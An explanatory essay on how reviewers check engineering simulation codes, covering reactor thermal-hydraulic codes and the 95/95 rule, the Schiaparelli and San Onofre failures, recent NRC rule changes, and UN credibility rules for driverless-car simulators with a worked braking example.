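Hering and colleagues concluded that experienced users could roughly simulate the flooding of an intact bundle with the codes, but in most cases not well enough for licensing. They named users' inexperience as a main reason for the larger errors. The codes may be better than these results suggest, because many participants struggled to model the rig's electrodes and cooling jacket, which a reactor doesn't have.

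The experiment was an imperfect reference too, because a leaking valve had let part of the inlet pipe drain before the flooding, so water reached the bundle later than planned. The organisers had to reconstruct the flow, partly with their own version of SCDAP/RELAP5, a code closely related to some of those under test. A reviewer who reads that a code "matched the experiment" should check which experimental values were calculated rather than measured.

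Experience would probably not remove all disagreement between users. Bajorek and colleagues describe a "user effect" in which equally proficient people get different results from the same code, because it allows several reasonable choices. The NRC has been writing guidelines to narrow the choices for TRACE, so that analysts use the same options and blocks for test rigs and for reactors. A validation report therefore supports a code only when its users follow the instructions followed in the validation. If the developer's best specialists ran the comparisons but a contractor will run the safety case, the reviewer can have the contractor calculate one of the experiments without seeing the measured results.

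### The 95/95 rule

Even a well-tested code gives uncertain results, because its inputs are uncertain. The break might be slightly larger than assumed, or steam might cool the rods less well. US rules used to require pessimistic assumptions for cooling accidents. Since 1988 they have also allowed realistic calculations, if the developer quantifies the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC set that probability at 95 percent.

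Analysts commonly show this by running the code many times. For each run, they draw a random value for every uncertain input from its possible range and record the peak cladding temperature. They need to know how many runs are enough.

Call $T_{95}$ the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows its value, but any single random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below it. The chance that $n$ independent runs all fall below it is $0.95^n$. If at least one run lands above $T_{95}$, the hottest run is above it too, and is therefore a safe upper bound for 95 percent of outcomes. The chance of this is $1 - 0.95^n$. To be 95 percent confident, analysts need

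$$1 - 0.95^n \geq 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

The hottest of 58 runs bounds 95 percent of outcomes with 94.9 percent confidence, and the hottest of 59 does so with 95.2 percent confidence. Analysts therefore need 59 runs, a number ONR also accepts, to bound 95 percent of outcomes with 95 percent confidence, which is called 95/95. They need the same number of runs however many uncertain inputs they vary.

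Suppose 59 runs for a reactor average 1,740°F and the hottest reaches 2,060°F (about 1,130°C). The limit is 2,200°F, so the design passes by 140°F. If one run had reached 2,210°F, the design would have failed, even with the other 58 far below the limit.

A developer in that position may be tempted to draw 59 new random sets and try again. If the design is unacceptable, with $T_{95}$ just above the limit, one batch of 59 runs still has about a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten batches passes is 39 percent. Developers may plan more runs, and with 93 they can use the second-hottest result instead of the hottest, but they have to decide this before seeing any results. A reviewer should ask for the planned number in writing and for the results of every run.

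Bajorek and colleagues report that codes of this kind often crash because of numerical trouble, commonly caused by sharp changes in conditions. A crashed run might have reached the highest temperature, so the developer should repair and finish it instead of replacing it with a new random run.

The rule covers only the uncertainty that the analysts put into the inputs, because all 59 runs use the same equations. If the code overestimates steam cooling and calculates every temperature 200°F too low, the real reactor could reach 2,260°F in a case where the code calculated 2,060°F. The rule's arithmetic would still be correct, but it would apply only to the code's results. Even a thousand runs would not help, because every result would still be 200°F too low.

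Developers have to estimate such errors from experiments. If tests at several scales show that the code's temperatures are typically 80°F too low, developers can add 80°F to the hottest run and still pass, at 2,140°F. This correction can't account for an effect that is missing from both the code and the tests.

### Schiaparelli

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost Schiaparelli, a Mars lander that was a trial run for a later mission, to an effect of this kind. The lander's engineers had checked the descent with a single simulator, running it many times with random variations in the inputs. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, sets out the findings of the inquiry board, which he chaired as ESA's inspector general.

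The lander entered the atmosphere correctly and opened its 12-metre parachute at about twice the speed of sound. As the parachute filled, the lander swung back and forth about two and a half times a second, faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor flagged its reading as saturated, and while the flag was set, the guidance software assumed that the lander was turning steadily in one direction at the sensor's maximum rate. This left the software's estimate of the lander's orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

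The swinging soon died away, but the wrong estimate remained. The lander's radar measured the distance to the ground along the capsule's axis, and the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get the height. The estimated tilt was 165 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.97, so a true height of 3.7 kilometres became about −3.6. A check between the radar and the rotation sensor failed for more than five seconds, after which the software used the radar anyway. Its designers had reasoned that landing without the radar was impossible, but had not considered that the tilt might be wrong.

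Schiaparelli's software calculated a height below ground level, so it released the parachute and fired the thrusters for only three seconds. The lander fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

The simulator could not have shown this swinging because its parachute model was too simple. When a parachute opens at supersonic speed, its area pulses and it pulls unevenly on the capsule. The inquiry found that the pulsing alone could explain the high rotation rates, but the simulator left it out, so more runs would not have revealed the problem. The parachute had opened at 2.05 times the speed of sound, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07, so an unusual opening speed was not the cause.

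NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier Mars landings had already shown that such violent motion was to be expected. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated Schiaparelli's parachute after the crash, many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but the inquiry found that the test would not have helped, because the drop would have been slower than sound and the parachute's pulsing grows rapidly above 1.4 times the speed of sound.

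Before the flight, the simulator's random runs had shown that rotation rates above 150 degrees a second were possible. Nobody explored what would happen if several unfavourable conditions combined around that case, and the engineers did not treat saturation as a danger to plan for.

They also wrongly believed that the sensor's flag would clear after 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up much longer. Nobody recorded the real figure when the sensor arrived or tested how the sensor behaved when saturated. The main contractor had written the sensor's model for the simulator without having the supplier validate it. The inquiry judged that if the flag had cleared after 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other weaknesses would probably never have come to light. ESA would then have had a successful flight that seemed to confirm a faulty parachute model, which it was planning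 to use as the basis for its next Mars lander's parachute model.

Tolker-Nielsen lists four root causes: parachute modelling that was not cautious enough, poor handling of the saturated sensor, too little provision for detecting and recovering from faults, and weak control over subcontractors and delivered equipment. The inquiry found that the results of random runs "become meaningless" if one of the simulator's models is not realistic enough. It recommended making a plan to verify every model and running worst-case calculations in addition to the random runs.

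A worst-case calculation also needs a model, and the inquiry accepted that parachutes may be too complex to model accurately. For the next lander, it therefore suggested adding a cruder method, in which engineers leave out the parachute physics and set the stress cases for the landing software by applying a pulling force that varies in strength and direction. It also advised ESA to have the Jet Propulsion Laboratory review the new parachute model with its own tools.

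## Repeating the calculation with a second code

A confirmatory calculation is a reviewer's own calculation of the developer's case, usually with a different code. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated Schiaparelli's parachute after the crash, and the same simulations would have been a confirmatory calculation if ESA had asked for them before the flight. Unlike an experiment, which tests a code on a rig, a confirmatory calculation covers the actual product under the conditions in the safety case, for which there are often no measurements.

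A reviewer often learns more when two codes clearly disagree than when they agree, because a clear disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. Both may be wrong even when they agree, since separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

### When a second calculation repays its cost

A detailed model of a reactor or a steam generator takes specialists weeks or months to build, so a reviewer has to choose which results to repeat. The best candidates are results close to their limit and results that nobody can test at full size before the product goes into use. A second calculation is also worthwhile when a developer applies an old code to a new kind of product, or when several departments pass results from one code to the next.

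A simpler check than a second code is sometimes enough. US nuclear quality rules list "alternate or simplified calculational methods" as one way to check a design, along with design reviews and tests. A hand calculation counts as a simplified method, and one would have exposed the error in Sleipner's tricell walls.

A second code adds little when both codes would take the doubtful number from the same source. In the US460 review, the NRC's staff doubted NuScale's damping figure of 1.5 percent. Another vibration code using that figure would have given much the same margin, so the staff were right to want a measurement.

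### How to run one

The reviewer starts by collecting the drawings, material properties and operating conditions. The developer's input file is a poor starting point because a reviewer who copies it also copies any mistakes in it, such as a pipe diameter typed as 0.35 metres instead of 0.53. The file is useful later for comparison.

The reviewer then builds a separate model, choosing its blocks and options independently, and records the result before looking at the developer's, as in a blind calculation.

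The comparison should include the quantities that lead to the final answer. The invented numbers below continue the example of a small break in a reactor pipe.

| Quantity | Developer's code | Reviewer's code |
|---|---|---|
| Water lost through the break in the first 10 minutes | 100 tonnes | 130 tonnes |
| Cooling of the hottest rod by steam (watts per square metre per °C) | 50 | 61 |
| Peak cladding temperature | 950°C | 960°C |

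The peak temperatures differ by only 10°C, but two much larger differences seem to nearly cancel, and comparing only the peaks would miss them. The reviewer's code calculates 30 percent more water loss. In the ranking table from the second section, a 10 percent error in the break flow changed the peak by 40°C, so this difference should raise it by about 120°C. The reviewer's code also calculates 22 percent better cooling of the rods, which should lower the peak by about 110°C. If the reviewer is right about the break and the developer is right about the cooling, the real peak is near 1,070°C, where the reaction between steam and zirconium would push it higher still.

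Finally, the reviewer has to explain every difference rather than tune the second model until it matches. One way is to put the developer's break flow into the reviewer's model, rerun it, and then do the same with the developer's cooling formula. If the two changes account for the whole gap, both sides know what they disagree about and can look for experiments that settle it.

### San Onofre

The San Onofre plant in California had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3. In 2004 its operator, Southern California Edison, chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build two new steam generators for each reactor. Each generator contained 9,727 tubes bent into a U. Flat metal strips called anti-vibration bars ran between the tubes at the bend and touched the longest ones at up to 12 points.

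Mitsubishi checked the tubes with codes run in sequence. FIT-III calculated the speed and density of the steam-water mixture between the tubes. FIVATS, a vibration code, used these results to calculate a stability ratio, the flow speed divided by the critical speed at which fluid elastic instability begins. Tubes are unstable when the ratio is above 1. Mitsubishi's highest calculated ratio was 0.54, so the design seemed to have a margin of almost a factor of two.

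FIT-III and FIVATS both had validation reports. The 2005 report on FIT-III concluded that the code was valid for predicting the speed and density of the flow in steam generators of this type. Mitsubishi had also compared FIT-III with measurements from CLOTAIRE, a French test facility, and with ATHOS, a flow code that the US power industry's research institute developed in the 1980s. It reported that FIT-III and ATHOS both matched the French data well. The NRC's inspectors had too little information to judge these comparisons. Their report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), found no overwhelming evidence that anyone had tested FIT-III adequately, but found nothing wrong with the validation of FIVATS.

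Mitsubishi also described its vibration analysis as cautious because it assumed that one of the 12 contact points was not working and multiplied the speeds from FIT-III by 1.5. The inspectors found that the factor of 1.5 added no caution, because the method needed it to match test data.

During the design, Edison's staff repeatedly questioned FIT-III's results and whether it was the right code, according to the NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013). Mitsubishi had hired consultants who knew large steam generators, but did not rigorously evaluate all of their concerns. It checked the flow speeds against those in its other steam generators with triangular tube layouts. But it had used FIT-III for those as well, so any error in the code's speeds would have been in both sets.

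Edison had a way to settle the question under its contract. The specification let Mitsubishi either supply a new flow model or update the plant's existing ATHOS model, and required it to hand over working copies of its codes. Edison nevertheless accepted the FIT-III results. It approved the vibration report in January 2008 and the flow report on 2 April, the month Mitsubishi finished building the first pair of steam generators.

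Unit 2 went back into service with its new steam generators in April 2010, and Unit 3 in February 2011. On 31 January 2012, while Unit 2 was down for refuelling, a radiation alarm sounded in Unit 3's control room. One tube was leaking about 75 gallons (280 litres) of radioactive water a day. That was half the licence limit, but the leak was growing, and the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at less than a millionth of the annual limit.

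The damage inside was much worse than the leak. Unit 3 had 326 tubes that had rubbed against each other. Edison pressure-tested 129 of them, and eight could not hold the required three times the normal operating pressure difference. A tube could have ruptured completely with no earlier sign of trouble.

### What the second code found

A team the NRC sent in March 2012 built its own ATHOS model of the steam generators. The NRC's follow-up inspection report, also titled *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), records that Mitsubishi built one too, but only after the leak. Only one tube appeared in all three analyses, so it gives the only direct comparison. The peak flow speed at that tube was 2.5 metres per second in FIT-III, 5.6 in Mitsubishi's run of ATHOS and 5.2 in the NRC's.

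On this tube, FIT-III was therefore too low by a factor of 2.1 to 2.2. Other comparisons gave larger factors. Mitsubishi's ATHOS speeds were about three times FIT-III's, even after Mitsubishi had multiplied the FIT-III speeds by 1.5. Westinghouse, using its own version of ATHOS, and the French company AREVA, using a separate code called CAFCA4, found speeds up to four times FIT-III's. These factors were probably larger mainly because the comparisons covered other tubes. The shared tube was in row 142, while the eight tubes that failed the pressure test were in rows 98 to 107. The NRC's model also showed a region where the flow exceeded 6 metres per second, the speed at which instability can begin in bundles like these, but the flow at the shared tube was below that speed in every calculation. The factor of four is also the largest disagreement found anywhere, so it is bound to exceed the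 disagreement at one tube chosen because everyone had modelled it.

The inspectors knew by the summer of 2012 that the speeds FIT-III calculated were too low, but not why. When they returned in August and September, Mitsubishi was still evaluating possible causes and trying to show that the FIT-III results had been valid for the original analysis.

The main cause was a misunderstanding between two departments. Mitsubishi's research centre at Takasago ran FIT-III and sent a spreadsheet of speeds to the steam generator designers, who typed them into FIVATS. In a triangular layout, the gap between neighbouring tubes is wide in one direction and narrow in another. The researchers knew that their speeds were for the wide gap, but the designers thought they were for the narrow gap, where the vibration formula requires the speed. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report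 No. 99901030/2013-201, Notice of Nonconformance* (2013), FIT-III's manual did not define the speed, and the designers' order did not specify which one they wanted.

The size of the error follows from a short formula. Water speeds up when it squeezes between tubes:

$$V_g = V_a\,\frac{P}{P-D}$$

$V_g$ is the speed in the gap, $V_a$ is the speed the flow would have without the tubes, $P$ is the distance between the centres of neighbouring tubes, and $D$ is the tube diameter, here 0.75 inches. For the wide spacing of 1.73 inches, $V_g/V_a = P/(P-D) = 1.73/0.98 = 1.77$. For the narrow spacing of 1.0 inch, the ratio is $1.0/0.25 = 4.0$, so the flow in the narrow gap is about 2.3 times as fast as in the wide one.

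Multiplying FIT-III's 2.5 metres per second by 2.3 gives about 5.7, almost exactly Mitsubishi's ATHOS result. The match is probably a little lucky, because the gap was only one of the causes that Mitsubishi identified, and FIT-III also underestimated the steam. Its highest void fraction, the share of the volume that is steam, was 0.95, compared with 0.996 in ATHOS, so FIT-III had about 12 times as much liquid water in the mixture at that point.

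The validation reports could not have caught the mix-up because neither covered the step where it occurred, when the speed was passed from FIT-III to FIVATS. FIT-III might have calculated the wide-gap speed correctly, and FIVATS did calculate the right ratio for the speed it was given. Mitsubishi had made the same mistake since 1992, when it adapted FIT-III from square to triangular layouts, and the error affected five plants. No other plant developed the instability, so years of trouble-free operation had seemed to support the method.

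### From 0.5 to more than 1

The following scaling uses some assumed numbers and only illustrates how a design ratio of 0.5 can end up above 1. With ASME's exponent, the vibration formula in the first section makes the critical speed proportional to the square root of the ratio of damping to density.

| Change | Effect on the ratio | Stability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi's design value, rounded | | 0.50 |
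| Flow speed of 5.6 instead of 2.5 m/s | × 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Mixture 2.5 times less dense, which raises the critical speed | ÷ 1.58 | 0.71 |
| Half the damping, because nearly dry steam calms a tube less (assumed) | × 1.41 | 1.00 |
| One more contact point that does not hold the tube (assumed to lower the critical speed by 10 percent) | ÷ 0.9 | 1.11 |

Correcting only the speed raises the ratio above 1, but this overstates the error, because thin steam exerts less force than a wetter mixture. The NRC's inspectors calculated that the errors in speed and density together had made Mitsubishi's ratios 20 to 40 percent too low. The third row fits that finding, since 0.50 is 30 percent below 0.71.

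With the corrected flow, most tubes still had ratios below 1, and only some exceeded 1 when the analysts assumed one inactive contact point. A reviewer who compared only the final conclusions would have seen the two codes agree on most tubes. The flow speeds differed by a factor of two or more, which was a much clearer warning.

### What the second code could not explain

Unit 2's steam generators had the same design and had run for almost twice as long, yet only two of their tubes had rubbed together. Edison's first inspection missed both, and technicians found them later with a more sensitive probe. The NRC's ATHOS model gave nearly the same flow in both units, so it could not account for 326 worn tubes in the other unit and only two in Unit 2. ATHOS calculates only the flow, not how firmly the bars grip the tubes.

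Since the flow was the same, the difference had to be in the support. Mitsubishi concluded that the bars in Unit 3 had pressed on the tubes less firmly, partly because the company had made those bars more precisely. Slightly twisted bars in Unit 2 had apparently held the tubes better. The NRC's consultants doubted some of the evidence for this, such as measurements that showed nearly the same gaps at the outermost tubes in both units. Westinghouse suspected that the two worn tubes in Unit 2 had simply been very close together.

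The vibration calculations were also inconclusive. With every bar working, neither Mitsubishi's model nor Westinghouse's predicted instability at full power. The analysts had to assume that two neighbouring contact points were loose, then four, and so on, until the models predicted instability. No experiment had confirmed those assumptions. The NRC checked the vendors' vibration arithmetic but did not build its own vibration model, so it repeated only the first half of the chain of calculations.

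Edison wanted to restart Unit 2 at 70 percent power. Several safety assessments for the restart relied on squeeze film damping, in which the thin layer of water between a tube and its support slows the tube's motion. The formula came from 1988 tests on a different kind of support at higher frequencies. NRC inspectors questioned the formula, and new tests in Canada and Japan followed. In the Canadian tests, which NRC inspectors attended in March 2013, the effect was negligible for flat bars at low frequency. Different companies had written the assessments, but several used the same unsuitable data.

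Edison announced on 7 June 2013 that it would permanently close both reactors. The NRC then stopped its review, so it never decided whether the restart plan was safe or why Unit 3 had worn so much faster.

Even the agreement about the flow was weaker evidence than it seemed, because three of the four new calculations used a version of ATHOS and took their starting conditions from another Mitsubishi code, which calculated the steam generator's overall flow and pressure. An error in that code would probably have made all three wrong. AREVA's result was stronger evidence because it came from a different code. Westinghouse had also compared ATHOS with measurements from full-size steam generators, and the region of fast, dry steam in the ATHOS results matched the area of the worst wear, though the region was larger.

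### The NRC's own codes

The NRC did not write ATHOS and has never approved it. For reactor accidents it has its own codes, each covering part of the problem:

| Code | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| SCALE | How neutrons interact with the fuel and other materials, and how the fuel changes as it burns |
| PARCS | How power is spread through the core, and how it changes from second to second |
| TRACE | The flow, pressure and temperature of the cooling water |
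| FAST | The temperature, swelling and possible bursting of a fuel rod |
| MELCOR | What happens if the core melts, including the release of hydrogen and radioactive material |

Staff can link these codes to analyze an accident in which a control rod shoots out of the core. SCALE supplies nuclear data to PARCS, which calculates the surge in power. TRACE calculates how the water responds, which changes the power again, and FAST then calculates whether the hottest fuel rod fails. At every link, staff need to check that the first code's output has the same definition and units as the second code's input, a check that Mitsubishi skipped.

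These codes have several limits as an independent check. One is that the NRC and the developers validate their codes against many of the same experiments, because large test facilities are rare and expensive. If an instrument in one of those experiments read 5 percent low, both codes may have inherited the error.

The codes can also share physics formulas. TRACE grew out of older government codes, including RELAP5, and NuScale adapted its own accident code from the same family. Two codes with a common origin may contain the same formula for how steam cools a rod. A reviewer can check by comparing the two theory manuals and marking every formula that appears in both. Agreement between the codes is not evidence that those formulas are correct, so they need to be tested against experiments.

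Repeating the calculation is hardest for new fuels and reactors. The experiments that support TRACE mostly represent reactors cooled by ordinary water. The NRC's staff wrote FAST for fuel pellets in a metal tube, but TRISO fuel has no such tube and consists of tiny grains, each with a ceramic coating. In the year to May 2026, the NRC licensed the first factory to make TRISO fuel commercially and issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. To model such designs, the staff often need the developer's own measurements, so part of the evidence for the second code comes from the company under review, even though the code itself is separate.

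### Changes to US reactor reviews in 2025 and 2026

Confirmatory calculations take experienced staff and time, and US policy now puts pressure on both. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and license reactors faster. A year later, the agency had finished 5 of 27 planned rules and proposed 7 more (NRC, 2026).

The order also narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that reviewed the US460. The committee is to do only the minimum the law requires and focus on issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy", according to PRIA's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* (2026), a summary of an official notice from June. It will take on other work only if the NRC's commissioners ask for it. The NRC narrowed the committee's role in November 2026, according to The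 Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

Reviewing only what is novel saves scarce experts' time, but it could easily miss important errors that are ordinary. At San Onofre, an unfamiliar vibration did the damage, but the mistake in the calculation was ordinary. A department had used the wrong one of two gaps in a standard formula.

The change with the most direct effect on repeated calculations is an April 2026 NRC proposal on demonstration reactors. The Department of Energy and the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, can authorise these reactors without an NRC licence. The proposal would let companies use those departments' reviews and test data when they apply to build a commercial version. In the announcement (NRC, 2026), Jeremy Bowen, who heads the agency's Office of Advanced Reactors, promised to "build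 on that work, not repeat it".

The NRC finalised the rule in the autumn of 2026. It amends two sets of licensing regulations, Parts 50 and 53, and takes effect 30 days after official publication, according to the NRC's text. Guidance for applicants has been in force since 23 November. Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement. They must also identify where the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor in design, site or hazards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

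Supporters of the rule, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, described the usual route as slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC also expects to have capacity for more reviews if its staff do not start each one from scratch. There is also a technical argument for the rule, since a working reactor can supply, at full size, the data that codes for new designs lack.

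Opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. Commenters feared that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, especially if some of the data are secret, and pointed out that military and civilian reactors may have different thresholds for acceptable risk. The NRC answered that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review" and added a subsection clarifying that its safety standards stay the same.

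That assurance depends on having people to do the reviews. The NRC has been losing staff at an unusual rate, and the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. An inexperienced analyst can run TRACE, but the blind exercise on the overheated rod bundle showed that the user can affect the results as much as the code does.

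The agency also proposed fixed caps on some of its review fees. The current hourly fees have a safety advantage, because they pay for a reviewer to spend another month on a doubtful result. Under a cap, the agency may have to cut back other work to cover that month.

I think the rule is reasonable for measurements but risky for conclusions. For example, if San Onofre Unit 2 had been a demonstration reactor, its record would have looked excellent, with 21 months of service, no leak, and no sign of tubes rubbing together in the first inspection. A reviewer who took that record as proof would have approved the same design for Unit 3, which leaked after 11 months. A demonstration reactor also never goes through most of the accidents that a safety case has to cover, so someone still has to calculate them.

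The NRC's staff could learn more from a demonstration reactor by predicting the results of its start-up tests with their own codes before they see the measurements. If the predictions match the measurements, the staff have grounds to use the same codes to analyze accidents at the commercial plant. Any mismatch helps them find where their models are wrong while the design is still easy to change.

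## Checking simulators used in place of real-world tests

Developers of driverless cars and fighter aircraft use simulators to test situations that are too rare, dangerous or costly to reproduce with the finished product. A reviewer must decide from a small number of physical tests whether to trust the results of thousands of simulated ones that nobody will repeat on a road or in the air.

Driverless cars are tested in simulators partly because road tests alone would require too much driving. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a driverless car has a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A software update can make some of that evidence out of date.

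The physical tests also cover mostly mild conditions. A test team can have a car brake for a foam pedestrian at 50 km/h, but it cannot send the car into a pile-up in fog. The developer needs the simulator most for severe conditions, which may lie outside the range in which it has been validated.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a simulator can mislead. If the simulated test is easier than the real one, it gives false confidence, because the simulated car avoids crashes that the real car would have. If it is harder, it gives false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator. A safety reviewer should worry more about false confidence, because false alarms at least lead somebody to look at the case again.

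Few of these simulators simulate everything. In software-in-the-loop testing, the real driving software controls a simulated car. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves on a track or test bed while virtual road users appear around it. Claims that a system was tested in simulation, or that a simulator was compared with real data, can therefore mean many things. Recorded camera images can show whether the software recognises a pedestrian, but not whether the car stops in time, because a recording does not change when the car brakes. A reviewer should ask whether the road, other road users, sensors, positioning, brakes and steering, and computer were each real, recorded or simulated, both in the simulator and in the tests used to check it.

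Researchers have studied in detail how closely simulation matches reality, but they have seldom measured the safety outcomes a regulator needs. A simulator that produces realistic images can still pass a car that fails on the track. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or what the software recognised in it, and 96 compared how the car drove. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 of those reported how often the car passed or failed a test or needed a human to take over.

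### The UN credibility assessment

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum where governments agree on vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries cooperate under two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in the 1958 agreement, most of which approve each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in the 1998 agreement, including the United States. These countries are expected to write it into their own law, in whole or in part, or tell the forum why they cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

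The new global rules for driverless vehicles rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service, and its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Much therefore depends on the manufacturer's own testing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says the draft applied the same requirement to track and road tests.

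These criteria grew out of earlier UN guidelines, which drafters proposed in July 2024 to turn into provisions on virtual testing. A detailed version is already in force in Annex 5 of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance systems that steer and brake while a driver keeps watch. Most of the annex is worded as recommendations. The difference in wording makes sense because a driver may catch a mistake that did not show up in simulation, while a driverless car has nobody to do so.

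Under the annex, the manufacturer first describes its toolchain, the set of linked models and programs that make up the simulator. It states what it will test with the toolchain and why the difference it tolerates between simulation and reality is acceptable for that purpose. It then rates the toolchain's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision, much as the FDA asks for medical devices. These ratings determine whether a tool needs the full assessment. The manufacturer may adjust the rating grid to suit its own case, so a reviewer should check the grid before the ratings.

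Simulation tools change often, so the manufacturer should keep every version that produced data for approval and be able to trace each result to its version. It should also record the internal review that accepted each new release. If a model uses random numbers, the manufacturer should still be able to rerun a case exactly.

Under the annex, the manufacturer should also document the training and experience of the team that validates the simulator and the team that uses it. If it relies on models from a supplier, it should explain why it trusts them. The annex recommends that the assessor "not substitute its judgment for that of the manufacturer" about the staff's experience and expertise. This is a weak point, because results depend on the people running the tool, as the exercise on the overheated rod bundle showed. An assessor who follows this recommendation can still give the staff a blind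 calculation to do.

Before comparing the simulator with reality, the manufacturer checks the software for errors, much as the developer of a reactor code does. The manufacturer should also try unusual combinations of inputs to find any that make the simulator behave unrealistically.

Validation can take place at four levels:

- single parts, such as the camera model, the brake model or the model of the weather
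- the car's movement on the simulated road
- the sensors in the simulated surroundings
- the whole system, with the sensors, the surroundings and the moving car affecting one another

The manufacturer chooses which measures to compare, such as how often the car detects an obstacle, when it starts to brake, or its speed over time, and sets the thresholds. The annex allows "one or more" of the four levels, depending on what the toolchain is for, so a manufacturer could argue that checking the parts is enough. A reviewer should insist on the fourth level for any claim that the car avoids a collision, because avoiding one depends on the whole chain.

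The manufacturer then estimates the uncertainty of the simulated results by working out how far errors in the input data, in values fitted to measurements and in the structure of the models could together shift them. One way to estimate the error from model structure is to run two kinds of model on the same case. A large uncertainty calls for a wider safety margin.

Finally, the assessor audits the documents and may test the complete toolchain. If the virtual tests do not match the physical ones closely enough, the assessor may ask for either to be repeated, and the manufacturer must explain the difference. The draft guidance on the 2026 rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), also covers confirmatory testing, in which the authority checks the vehicle's performance itself.

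### A braking test

The numbers in this example are invented. A driverless car is following another car, which suddenly changes lanes and reveals a broken-down vehicle 25 metres ahead. The manufacturer has simulated 1,000 variants of this scenario at speeds from 40 to 60 km/h, 700 on dry roads and 300 on wet ones. The simulated car stopped in time in all 1,000.

To check the simulator, the manufacturer drove a real car at a soft dummy vehicle on a dry track, five times at each of three speeds. It had decided beforehand to accept errors of up to 10 percent in the stopping distance, which it measured from the moment the obstacle became visible.

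| Speed | Track, average of five runs | Track, longest run | Simulator | Error against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 12.5 m | 12.9 m | 11.7 m | −0.8 m (6%) |
| 50 km/h | 18.0 m | 18.6 m | 16.9 m | −1.1 m (6%) |
| 60 km/h | 24.4 m | 25.1 m | 23.0 m | −1.4 m (6%) |

All three errors are within the tolerance, so the simulator passes by the manufacturer's own rule. But at 60 km/h the simulated car stops 2 metres short of the dummy, while the real car stopped only 0.6 metres short on average and hit the dummy in one run out of five. The 10 percent tolerance, about 2.4 metres at this speed, is larger than the simulated gap. That tolerance would have been acceptable if the simulated car had stopped 10 metres short.

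The direction of the error matters too. The simulated car always stopped sooner than the real one, which is the unsafe direction, and the error in metres grew with speed. A reviewer would want to know why. The stopping distance is roughly

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ is the delay before it brakes, and $a$ is how hard it brakes. Suppose the recordings show that the real car took 0.45 seconds to react and braked at 8.2 metres per second squared, while the simulator used 0.40 seconds and 8.5. At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), the shorter delay accounts for 0.8 metres of the error and the stronger braking for 0.6.

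If the manufacturer put the measured values into the simulator, it would match the track almost perfectly, but the fifteen runs would no longer be a test because they had been used for tuning. The reviewer could accept the tuned simulator only after new runs, or could leave the simulator unchanged and correct its results, which is quicker. The largest difference between the simulator and any real run was 2.1 metres, so a simulated stop counts as a pass only if more than 2.1 metres remain. Five runs per speed are too few to show the car's worst performance, so a cautious reviewer would require a somewhat larger margin.

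The authority then chooses two cases that the manufacturer did not use for the comparison and asks for the simulated results before the car runs. At 55 km/h on a dry road, the simulator calculates 19.8 metres and the car takes 21.1, an error of the usual size. At 50 km/h on a wet road, the simulator calculates 20.4 metres and the car takes 25.0. The simulator allowed for a slippery road, but the real car also began to brake 0.2 seconds later than in the simulation, perhaps because spray hid the obstacle from its camera.

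The authority accepts the simulator for dry roads at 40 to 60 km/h, with the 2.1-metre correction, and rejects it for wet roads. The manufacturer had reported passes for all 1,000 variants. Of the 700 dry variants, 640 still pass. The other 60 must be tested on the track or counted as failures, and the 300 wet variants have to wait for a better model.

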